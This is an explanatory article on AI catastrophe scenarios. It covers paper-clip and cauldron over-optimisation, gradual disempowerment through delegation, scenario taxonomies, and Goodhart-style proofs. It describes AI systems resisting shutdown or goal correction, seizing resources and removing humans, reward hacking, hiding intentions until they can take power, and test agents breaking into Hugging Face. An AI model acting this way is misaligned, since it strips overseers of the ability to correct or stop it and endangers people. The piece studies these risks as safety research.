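# Concrete scenarios of AI catastrophe: tasks carried too far, decisions handed over, and the dispute about them

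## What is an AI catastrophe scenario, and what are the main ones?

An AI catastrophe scenario describes a chain of events that leads from an AI system's use or behaviour to mass harm. Researchers use these scenarios to ask whether AI could do as much damage as a pandemic or a war, and at what points someone could prevent it. Two scenarios cover much of the range.

In one scenario, somebody tells a very capable machine to make paper clips but sets no limit. The machine keeps turning material into paper clips long after anyone wants more, and eventually uses up what people need to live. It has not malfunctioned, and it has no wish to harm anyone.

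In the other scenario, people gradually hand decisions over to AI, without any machine running out of control. A government lets software decide benefit claims, then set budgets, then assess military warnings, because the software is fast and usually right. The officials who used to do this work retire or fall out of practice. When ministers eventually want to overrule the system, nobody is left who can tell whether it is wrong or run the state without it.

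The paper clip machine is a case of task over-optimisation, which means pursuing an assigned task further than its giver wanted, or by means the giver would have refused. It also illustrates misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. The government's trouble comes from delegation, which means letting an AI system make, or effectively settle, decisions that people used to make. If the same thing happens across many institutions, the result is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the people those institutions depended on. Both stories end in loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Much of the current worry is about agents, AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human input between steps.

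### How much harm counts

The word "catastrophe" covers harms of very different sizes. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts for a study published in June 2026. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single large hurricane can cost $100 billion, so a scenario may meet this definition without threatening any country's survival. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, sorts harms by how widely they spread and how long they last. An AI-driven attack on one country's power grid is serious but local, while global catastrophic and existential risks affect people across the world and over many generations.

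An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or to steer its own future. Definitions agree that the loss must be permanent, but they differ over whose future is at stake. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh follows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. She notes that Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, wrote more broadly of "Earth-originating intelligent life". If machines replaced humanity and went on to flourish, that would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, but arguably not on Bostrom's.

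Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three endpoints:

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and an argument that it will be needs further biological and technological assumptions.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: some people may survive, but humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Recovery would not have to mean rebuilding today's states or technologies.
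- Permanent human disempowerment: people may live on, even in prosperity, but they have no meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and no realistic way to win it back.

Human extinction and permanent disempowerment are different outcomes, and both differ from a disaster that kills millions but from which humanity recovers. Surveys often combine the first two, which makes the distinction between them easy to miss. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question, word for word, to language models. An answer to this question doesn't show how much of the probability is for everyone dying and how much is for everyone living comfortably under arrangements they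 cannot change.

### The parts of a complete scenario

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the steps that lead from an AI fault to an existential outcome: a hazardous AI process has consequential effects in the real world, the effects spread on a large scale, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and preservation or recovery fails. Steps can coincide, and the outcome can become permanent while the disaster is still under way. But a scenario that skips one of these steps has a gap that its author should explain.

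An AI catastrophe can start with an autonomous system that has the wrong objective, people who use a working system to do harm, an organisation that deploys carelessly, or competitors who push one another into deploying too soon, and none of these requires a hostile machine. An objective is often wrong because it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as a test score is for learning. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. One familiar result is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting the way it is scored instead of doing the intended task.

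An initial failure does little damage unless the system has further capabilities, and a system acting on its own would need advanced ones. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, AI would still have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, concealing its actions and evading supervision, getting into systems that act on the real world, and resisting attempts to switch it off. Axios cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report as judging that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but also pointed to recent agents that had acted autonomously and harmfully. Misuse requires less of the AI, since a human attacker can supply the planning and the motive.

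Some researchers expect dangerous abilities to come with dangerous aims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that capable agents with very different goals will adopt the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this can happen, but argue that it depends on the system and the constraints around it, so a capable AI will not necessarily seek power.

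An AI system's access is separate from its capability. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide access into three things that people can decide: deployment context (the intended use and the environment), affordances (the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world) and permissions (the authorisations to use those affordances). The same model could black out a city if it operated a power grid's switches, but not if it only wrote reports about the grid. Stix and colleagues focus on these external factors because researchers still understand too little about how a model's own abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control.

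Most software failures stay small, but when essential institutions share the same models, infrastructure or decision procedures, one mistake appears in many places at once. Shutting the system down then works only if someone notices the problem, the system is not running in too many places, and people can manage without it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts, makes the problem harder to notice.

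The failure to recover needs the most proof, especially when the predicted outcome is extinction. People live in many places and in different circumstances, and some of them would adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that financial collapse, regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. An argument for extinction has to show why intervention, survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. Measured against this list, the paper clip story is very incomplete, because it describes the starting failure well but assumes everything else without argument.

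Whether people can still intervene depends on two things that may grow at different speeds. Sienicki and Sienicki write C_AI(t) for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The difference is the capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

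If capability grows faster than control (dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt), the gap G between them widens (dG/dt > 0). Neither quantity has an agreed unit, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, so the formula gives no safety threshold or probability. The gap can widen and still leave an adequate margin, or already be unsafe while staying the same.

The case of the government that cannot overrule its software follows a different causal chain, because it may involve no disaster. People give AI authority over important decisions, and meaningful human agency erodes. The realistic means of restoring it then disappear, and the disempowerment becomes permanent. Delegation alone is little evidence of this outcome, because a state can still reverse course if it keeps effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone arguing for the scenario has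 to explain how those could stop working. Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up and weaken society until it collapses.

Evidence for one link in the chain is not evidence for the next. A high score on a hard exam is evidence about capability, and a break-in by an AI agent is evidence about access and containment, but neither helps much in judging whether humanity could rebuild. Blocking an essential link closes that route to catastrophe, although other routes may remain open or may depend on the same weak safeguard.

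### The catalogues

Several groups have tried to list the scenarios. Their lists differ because they sort by different things: cause, outcome, severity, or which people hold power at the end.

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors sorted AI catastrophe scenarios by cause into four groups. Malicious use means individuals or groups deliberately using powerful AI to cause widespread harm. In an AI race, competition drives companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. Organisational risks are accidents that grow out of human error and complex systems. Rogue AIs are agents that people struggle to control because the agents are far more intelligent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still took its list of causes from this scheme in November 2026. The paper clip machine falls under rogue AIs, and the dependent government fits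 best under the AI race, since ceding control is one of the hazards of a race. The four groups overlap a good deal. For instance, a race is mainly a reason why people fail to stop the other kinds of disaster.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes another scheme, based on accountability, with six types: diffusion of responsibility, effects "bigger than expected", effects "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. This scheme would help a legislator who wants to know whom to hold responsible, but it would be less useful to an engineer because the same technical fault could fall under several types.

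*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only the worst outcome, omnicide, in which all or almost all humans die. Critch and Tsimerman offer their examples as possibilities that people can work to avoid. They explain that large institutions need some public support before they act, and that describing these scenarios publicly may help create it. They also point out that any means of preventing omnicide requires somebody to hold the power to prevent it, which raises the political question of who that should be.

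Stix and colleagues organise their taxonomy around severity. They took 12 concrete loss-of-control scenarios from the literature and rated each on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this they derived three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in the extinction of humanity. The ratings are rough, because the axes use an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and economic impact stands in for both severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues warn against treating the boundaries as exact. They also leave out human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain, so their chart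 does not include the government story.

Legislators have begun to write loss of control into law, but definitions of it differ. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which could cover ordinary malfunctions. The Gladstone Action Plan, a set of policy proposals from 2024, reserves the term for a system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. The definition in the International AI Safety Report implies that there is no clear way to regain control, which the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act does not necessarily imply. An agent that escapes its restrictions for an afternoon would therefore count as a loss of control under some of these definitions but not others.

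Stix and colleagues argue that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually. They reason that economic and strategic pressure will put more capable systems into critical settings with wider permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a single trigger is enough to cause a loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or a plain malfunction, and nobody can guarantee that malfunctions will never occur, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. That point is more useful than the overall prediction, which is theoretical, relies heavily on an open-ended time frame, and includes no estimate of how likely any particular scenario is.

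The largest of the catalogues is AIxrisks, a review from November 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language news report, gives its outline. The reviewers screened 3,184 documents and kept 58 that describe at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or an entrenched dystopia. From these they drew 95 scenarios, which they arranged in eight families:

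- AI comes to control the future, through a single uncontrolled system, through several independent systems, through a coordinated group of systems, or because people gradually hand over authority.
- A few people end up with the power, through a totalitarian regime that AI supports, or through the inequality that follows when AI displaces workers.
- AI magnifies human destructiveness, through inventions with fatal consequences or through automated war.

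The numbers that RBC-Ukraine gives for these groups cannot all be right. It lists 60 scenarios for AI control, one for concentrated human power and three for destruction, a total of 64, which leaves 31 unaccounted for. The group for concentrated human power also contains two families, so it can hardly have only one scenario. The families are safer to use than the counts. The reviewers also caution that the number of scenarios in a family does not indicate how likely it is.

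*Solving the Right Problem*, a project page from the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, probably describes the same review at an earlier stage. Reviewers look for documents that develop a threat model, which is an account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or a framework for classifying such accounts. They exclude work on bias, privacy or misinformation that has no link to an existential outcome. The initial documents came from academic databases and from the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish. The resulting count therefore measures how many scenarios worried researchers have thought of, and a paper showing that one of them could not happen would not lower it.

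Concentrated human power is a minor part of the press account of AIxrisks, but *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) is a catalogue of scenarios about it. The pseudonymous author assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend, then asks how fewer than 25 people could come to control humanity's future. The two main routes both involve heads of government. Either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company. Company heads acting alone would have a harder time, mainly because their own government could see the company becoming too powerful and stop it. The author's probabilities combine gut estimates with a simple model and don't deserve much weight. But the scenarios are a useful corrective to the paper clip story, because in them the machine's obedience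 makes the outcome possible.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) catalogues the ways humanity might avoid being destroyed by AI. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In every survival story, one of these premises fails. The first premise fails if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming that powerful, or if humanity bans the research. The second fails if the goals of powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity, or if people reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would not. It is fair to ask optimists which of these stories they believe.

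Some researchers question whether the literature behind these lists is sound. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and examined their assumptions. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary from the Swiss research institute where Bareis works, describes a fragmented discourse with "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Their sample differs from the AIxrisks sample, since much of the scenario writing appears on forums and never goes through peer review. This difference does little to defend the literature, but it means the criticism applies first to the scholarly papers.

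### The debate of September 2026

AI researchers had warned of such outcomes for years, but the public argument over how plausible they are grew more heated in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned because he believed that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, and several industry executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons. Axios published an explainer of the scenarios on 9 September, and the Associated Press published *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) on 23 September. A version of the AP piece in the Los Angeles Times, *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), covered nuclear war, engineered disease and runaway AI, and noted that many researchers fear people using AI against their enemies more than AI agents deciding to end humanity. It also quoted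 Coxon, who had written that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity: "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the arguments as "sci-fi" that helps the laboratories recruit.

The argument continued into November, after agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.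 Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but grants that software can do terrible damage without any. Its two writers say they are not experts in AI and draw on long experience of environmental predictions of doom. They ask both critics and believers to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe, including the assumptions and mathematics behind them.

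## How could an AI cause disaster by doing its task too thoroughly?

The paper clip machine is one of several thought experiments about task over-optimisation, which date back to at least 1960. The calculation behind them takes only a few lines.

### From literal-minded magic to paper clips

The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared learning machines to the magic in old tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes a bottle factory run by a program that maximizes productivity. The factory makes so many bottles it can't sell that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

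Wiener thought disaster follows when people describe their purpose incompletely and then cannot step in fast enough to correct the machine. He expected stepping in fast enough to become harder, because draughts programs of his day could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. He wrote that people who use such machines had better be sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

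Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested an example in which the goal has a clear end. A machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem connected with prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build computers to work on it. In a stronger version, described in LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, the machine converts all available mass into processors. A single proof would complete the task, but the machine does the damage before it finds one.

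The paper clip example came later, in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which discusses superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom argued that such a machine need not have humanlike motives and might care only about making as many paper clips as possible. This could happen by accident, he wrote, if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine would then turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paper clip factories. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, the example uses paper clips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal has little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

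Retellings often change Bostrom's paper clip story. In the Los Angeles Times version, somebody tells the AI to make paper clips, which makes the disaster sound like the result of an order taken too literally. In Bostrom's version, the machine makes paper clips because that is its top goal, whatever its designers meant. The newspaper also uses the story to illustrate what Bostrom called a "false utopia", but he used that term for a separate, subtler failure, in which the machine creates a world that people today might call desirable but that has permanently lost something essential.

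In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described two ways for a goal to go wrong. In perverse instantiation, the machine meets the criteria of its goal but violates the intentions behind it. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. In infrastructure profusion, the machine turns much of the reachable world into equipment for pursuing its goal, as Minsky's machine does. Better wording might prevent the first failure, but it might not prevent the second, because Minsky's machine would deliver exactly the proof its makers asked for.

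Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, gives a general reason to expect such results, quoted in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017). When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. In Wiener's factory, the objective depends on the number of bottles produced but not on the unsold stock or the owner's bank balance, so nothing in the objective keeps either within bounds. This does not always happen, because a neglected variable moves to an extreme only if moving it helps with the objective.

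### The cauldron, worked through

Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies how to give advanced AI the right goals. He illustrated the problem with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. His talk drew on one that Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, gave at Stanford in 2016, and MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of that earlier talk. The broom's score could hardly be more modest:

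U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and 0 if it is not

The broom gets no extra points for adding water once the cauldron is full. Its program predicts the expected score of each available action and picks one that scores highly. But the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, since the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Adding more water can therefore still raise the expected score.

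Suppose that the broom is 99% sure the cauldron is full, and that another bucket would add 0.01 percentage points. The expected scores are:

- Stop: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9900
- Pour: 0.9901 × 1 + 0.0099 × 0 = 0.9901

Pouring wins by 0.0001. Since nothing counts against pouring, the broom pours.

The gain cannot stay the same forever, because 100 such buckets would bring the broom to complete certainty. A more realistic assumption is that every bucket removes one hundredth of whatever doubt is left, which gives the same gain for the first bucket and smaller gains afterwards. After *n* buckets, the probability that the cauldron is full is:

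p(n) = 1 − 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ

That comes to about 99.63% after 100 buckets and more than 99.9999% after 1,000. The next bucket then adds only about four billionths of a point, but that is still a gain, so the broom never has a reason to stop.

Meanwhile, the workshop floods. Yudkowsky's slides for the Stanford talk, *AI Alignment*, list part of what a person would care about: 1 point for a full cauldron, minus 10 for a flooded workshop, minus 1,000 if somebody dies, plus 0.2 if it is funny, "and a whole lot more". On that scale, a flood cancels the value of ten full cauldrons, but the broom's own score leaves out the flood.

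If the broom receives a small penalty for each bucket, it pours only while the next bucket's gain, 0.0001 × 0.99ⁿ, is larger than the penalty.

| Cost per bucket | Further buckets poured | Final probability that the cauldron is full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 0.000001 | 459 | 99.99% |
| 0.00005 | 69 | 99.50% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 99.00% |

Even a tiny penalty per action makes the broom stop eventually, and a moderate one makes it stop at once. But the penalty limits only the number of actions, and a single action can be enormous. Suppose that diverting a river through the workshop counts as one action and adds 0.9 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.001, the broom would not pour another bucket, but it would still divert the river, because the gain of 0.009 is nine times the penalty.

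The charge should therefore depend on how much an action changes the world. Yudkowsky considered subtracting a term for impact, so that a full cauldron scores 1 − Impact and an empty one scores 0 − Impact. The difficulty is measuring impact. One way is to count the things that an action disturbs, but gravity connects everything, so an agent that understands physics would find that every action disturbs every particle and carries the same penalty. Another is to add up how far each variable *i* ends up from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing:

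Impact(a) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)‖

Here *a* is the action and ∅ is doing nothing. Under this rule, an agent that cures a patient's cancer has an incentive to make sure the patient dies anyway, because that keeps the death statistics unchanged. It could also rearrange the atmosphere freely, because weather is chaotic and any small disturbance would have changed it completely within a year.

Another suggestion is to let the agent settle for a good enough result. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, examines a rule that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. At 99% the broom has passed this threshold, so it may stop. But a plan that reaches 99.999999% by flooding the valley also passes, and the rule doesn't favour either plan. The broom could also build a second machine that does maximise, if that were an easy way to pass the threshold.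 A safe rule would have to exclude extreme plans. Arbital discusses one partial attempt, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better plans instead of searching for the best.

Even a well-behaved top-level goal may not be enough to prevent disaster. Soares points out that a large system can contain smaller processes with their own objectives, such as minimising memory use, and any of those objectives might be open-ended.

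### From a flooded workshop to a catastrophe

A flooded workshop harms hardly anyone, so the argument for catastrophe relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different agents would share some subgoals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini include self-improvement among these subgoals. In their example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems has no use for money as such, but money would pay for research assistants and computers.

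The resources useful to a very powerful AI system include those that keep people alive. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's current views, lists air, sunlight, water, food and the human body itself as matter or energy that could serve almost any goal. The system would also have a reason to remove people because they might build a rival system. People might also die as a side effect, if rapidly multiplying machinery produced enough waste heat to make the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win.

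Resistance to being switched off follows from the same arithmetic as the buckets. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Mickey will stop the broom early, and that the cauldron would then end up full only half the time. The expected score is:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.9655

If the broom can prevent the interruption, the score returns to 0.99, a gain of 0.0245. That is 245 times the value of the first extra bucket. Another version of Soares's talk, *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, includes an example from Russell in which the robot's behavior also doesn't depend on emotion. A robot sent to fetch milk from the supermarket takes the safer of two routes because it can't fetch the milk if it is destroyed.

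A system would have a similar reason to protect its goal. Bostrom argued in 2003 that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally turn itself into one that wants Y, because that would make X less likely. He offered this as reassurance, since a friendly superintelligence could be relied on to stay friendly. But the same reasoning implies that a superintelligence with a mistaken goal would resist correction.

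Building in an off switch is harder than it sounds. The obvious method is to change the broom's score when somebody presses a button, so that it then earns its point by suspending itself. But if suspending itself is easier than keeping the cauldron full, the broom gains by getting someone to press the button, and if it is harder, the broom gains by stopping them. Researchers tried adding a correction that makes the two outcomes equally valuable. The broom then has no reason to tamper with the button, but it acts as though nobody will ever press it, and it would accept a software update that deletes the button's code as useless. Soares wanted a design that lets operators switch the system's goal, gives the system no incentive to control the switch, and gives it an incentive to keep the switch working. In 2017 he knew of no design that did all three.

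### What the argument assumes

How worrying this is depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that the goal is open-ended. The paper clip goal is open-ended because there is no limit to the number of clips, and the cauldron goal is because the agent can always become a little more certain that it has succeeded. An agent that is scored only on what happens before five o'clock gains nothing from a factory that opens next year, although it might still do something drastic before the deadline. Extra resources also don't help with every goal, and Bales and colleagues mention the goal of doing nothing as an example.

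The agent must also plan far ahead, because gathering money or computers takes effort now and helps only later, so an agent that considered only its next step would never do it. MIRI expects useful AIs to plan this way, since in its view solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise argues that systems with goals will be good at complex tasks, so developers will have reason to build them. By contrast, Bales and colleagues report that Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that developers can and should create advanced AI that has no goals in this sense.

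The danger also depends on capability. An agent gains nothing from starting a fight it would lose, and MIRI accepts that interference from a system less intelligent than humans may be only a nuisance. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, dismissed the scenario on these grounds. It described an AI that shuts down phone networks and traffic lights to secure a restaurant table, and called such stories science fiction because existing systems carried out specific tasks and could not plan the necessary steps. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 made clear that this claim no longer holds. The essay also argued that AI had no autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure, but that depends on what people choose to connect.

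Some philosophers have questioned individual subgoals. Peter Salib doubts that an AI would want to improve itself, because it might be unable to control its improved successor's goals. Dmitri Gallow examined several proposed subgoals and found that only some are plausibly convergent. However, his negative results assume an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and no developer builds an agent that way. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2015 that what matters is whether these subgoals serve the goals that future systems will really have. Bales and colleagues conclude that both sides should pay more attention to which goals those are. This seems right, and it weakens any argument that predicts a particular product's behavior directly from claims about most possible goals.

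We also don't know whether an AI trained on human examples would choose its actions as the broom does. A programming agent that searched for the actions most likely to produce finished software might well discover that taking over more computers would help, while one that had learned the habits of ordinary programmers might never consider this. Training could produce either kind of agent, or a mixture, and the cauldron calculation applies fully only to the kind that searches.

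### Would it know what people meant?

Many people first respond to the paper clip story by objecting that no intelligent machine could be so stupid. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, made this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He objected that the story requires a machine brilliant enough to remake the world but unable to understand a simple request, because he regards working out what a speaker means from context as part of intelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun focused more on the machine's builders, arguing in a public exchange with Russell in 2019 that they would have to be very foolish to give a powerful system an open-ended objective without safeguards.

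The standard answer to Pinker is that a machine may correctly infer what people meant and still not act on it. The broom's program has one part that predicts what will happen and another that assigns the score. Greater intelligence improves the predictions. A more intelligent broom would predict that the flood will horrify Mickey, but his horror is not part of the score, so the broom could use the prediction only for planning, for example to anticipate that he will come back with an axe. Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people who understand this still use birth control.

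The answer depends on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis if intelligence means only skill at achieving goals. But they argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them, and that such a system would not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way. Those examples are a good reason not to count on reflection to prevent disaster, although they don't show how often it would help.

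The answer doesn't rule out a better version of the objection, which is that if a machine can work out what people mean, its designers could make that understanding part of its goal. Bostrom similarly suggested, in the paper that introduced the paper clip example, that people could ask a superintelligence to help determine the real intention behind a request, which would reduce the danger from bad wording. Soares also thought designers would not need to state values as precisely if a system were good at learning them.

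Language models have made this suggestion much more concrete. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already judge outcomes much as a thoughtful person would. He claimed that MIRI's researchers had expected human values to be hard to specify in a form that a machine could use, not that they had expected AI to fail to understand them. A model that gives sensible verdicts on request, he argued, comes close to such a specification. Developers could then use the verdicts to score another system's plans, and a plan that flooded the workshop would score badly.

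Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answered that Barnett had misread them. They said their concern had always been how to get an AI to pursue human values, not whether it could describe them. The older texts give both sides some support. Soares's first explanation for the flood is that Mickey's score left out things Mickey cares about, which is a problem of specification. Later in the same talk, he says the most important part of the problem is being able to confirm that a system's internal targets match the ones its designers selected for. Barnett has a fair point about the famous illustrations, but MIRI was concerned with internal goals before he criticized them.

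*The Problem*, which sets out MIRI's current position, separates outer alignment, or choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, or getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers both unsolved and inner alignment the more fundamental problem. Developers are not even on course for a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe like those in the genie stories, it argues, because they cannot yet make a superintelligence reliably adopt the goal they choose. An AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having the values behind them. MIRI compares training to teaching a tiger not to eat its keeper, which does not make the tiger care whether the keeper lives. On this view, an AI that destroyed the world would probably be pursuing something nobody asked for, and the paper clips stand for that unintended goal.

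A small experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues, which Bales and colleagues describe, illustrates how an unintended goal could arise. The researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it from attack, but it kept collecting shields in places without monsters, where this wasted effort. The reward was correct, but the system had learned a habit that served the goal only when there were monsters around.

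Barnett and MIRI therefore disagree less about what language models understand than about whether training makes them act on their understanding of human intentions. If it does, even in situations they never met in training, then the broom is a poor guide to future AI. MIRI doubts that tests can settle this in advance, because a system with no chance to take power may behave differently from one that has it, just as a candidate's conduct in a supervised board game would tell you little about how they would govern. That is a reason to be cautious about good test results, but it does not make failure likely. To argue that failure is likely, MIRI relies mainly on the comparison with evolution and on the claim that training tends to instil proxies of its target. The shield-collecting system is a very small example of this.

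## When does pursuing a measure harder make the real result worse?

Pursuing a measure often improves both the measure and the real result at first. Under some conditions, pursuing it further makes the real result worse. Researchers have worked out several of these conditions mathematically and have traced the turning point in experiments on language models.

### When the measure leaves something out

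Suppose a town has ten units of resources to divide between a good that it counts, *a*, and a good that it doesn't count, *b*. It tells an agent to make *a* as large as possible, but the residents value ln *a* + ln *b*. With the natural logarithm, ln, each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, and the total value falls without limit as either good approaches zero.

| Split (*a*, *b*) | Proxy | Real value |
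|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 2 | 2.77 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 3.22 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | About 0 |
| (9.999, 0.001) | 9.999 | −4.6 |

The proxy and the real value rise together up to (5, 5). Moving a little more from *b* to *a* adds value at a rate of 1/*a* and removes it at a rate of 1/*b*, so the move lowers the real value once *a* exceeds *b*. At (9.9, 0.1), the loss is about a hundred times the gain. The proxy cannot exceed 10, but the real value falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

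Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Real value V depends continuously on L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- Resources are limited. A state *s* is feasible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- The proxy is continuous, depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and increases with each of those.
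- The agent optimises completely, so the proxy approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.
- For every level *u*, the set of feasible states with V ≥ *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on *u*.

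Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy of this kind, by any method, eventually brings real value down to *u* or lower, however low *u* is. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee, because without it there is some incomplete proxy that an agent could optimise completely without keeping real value down.

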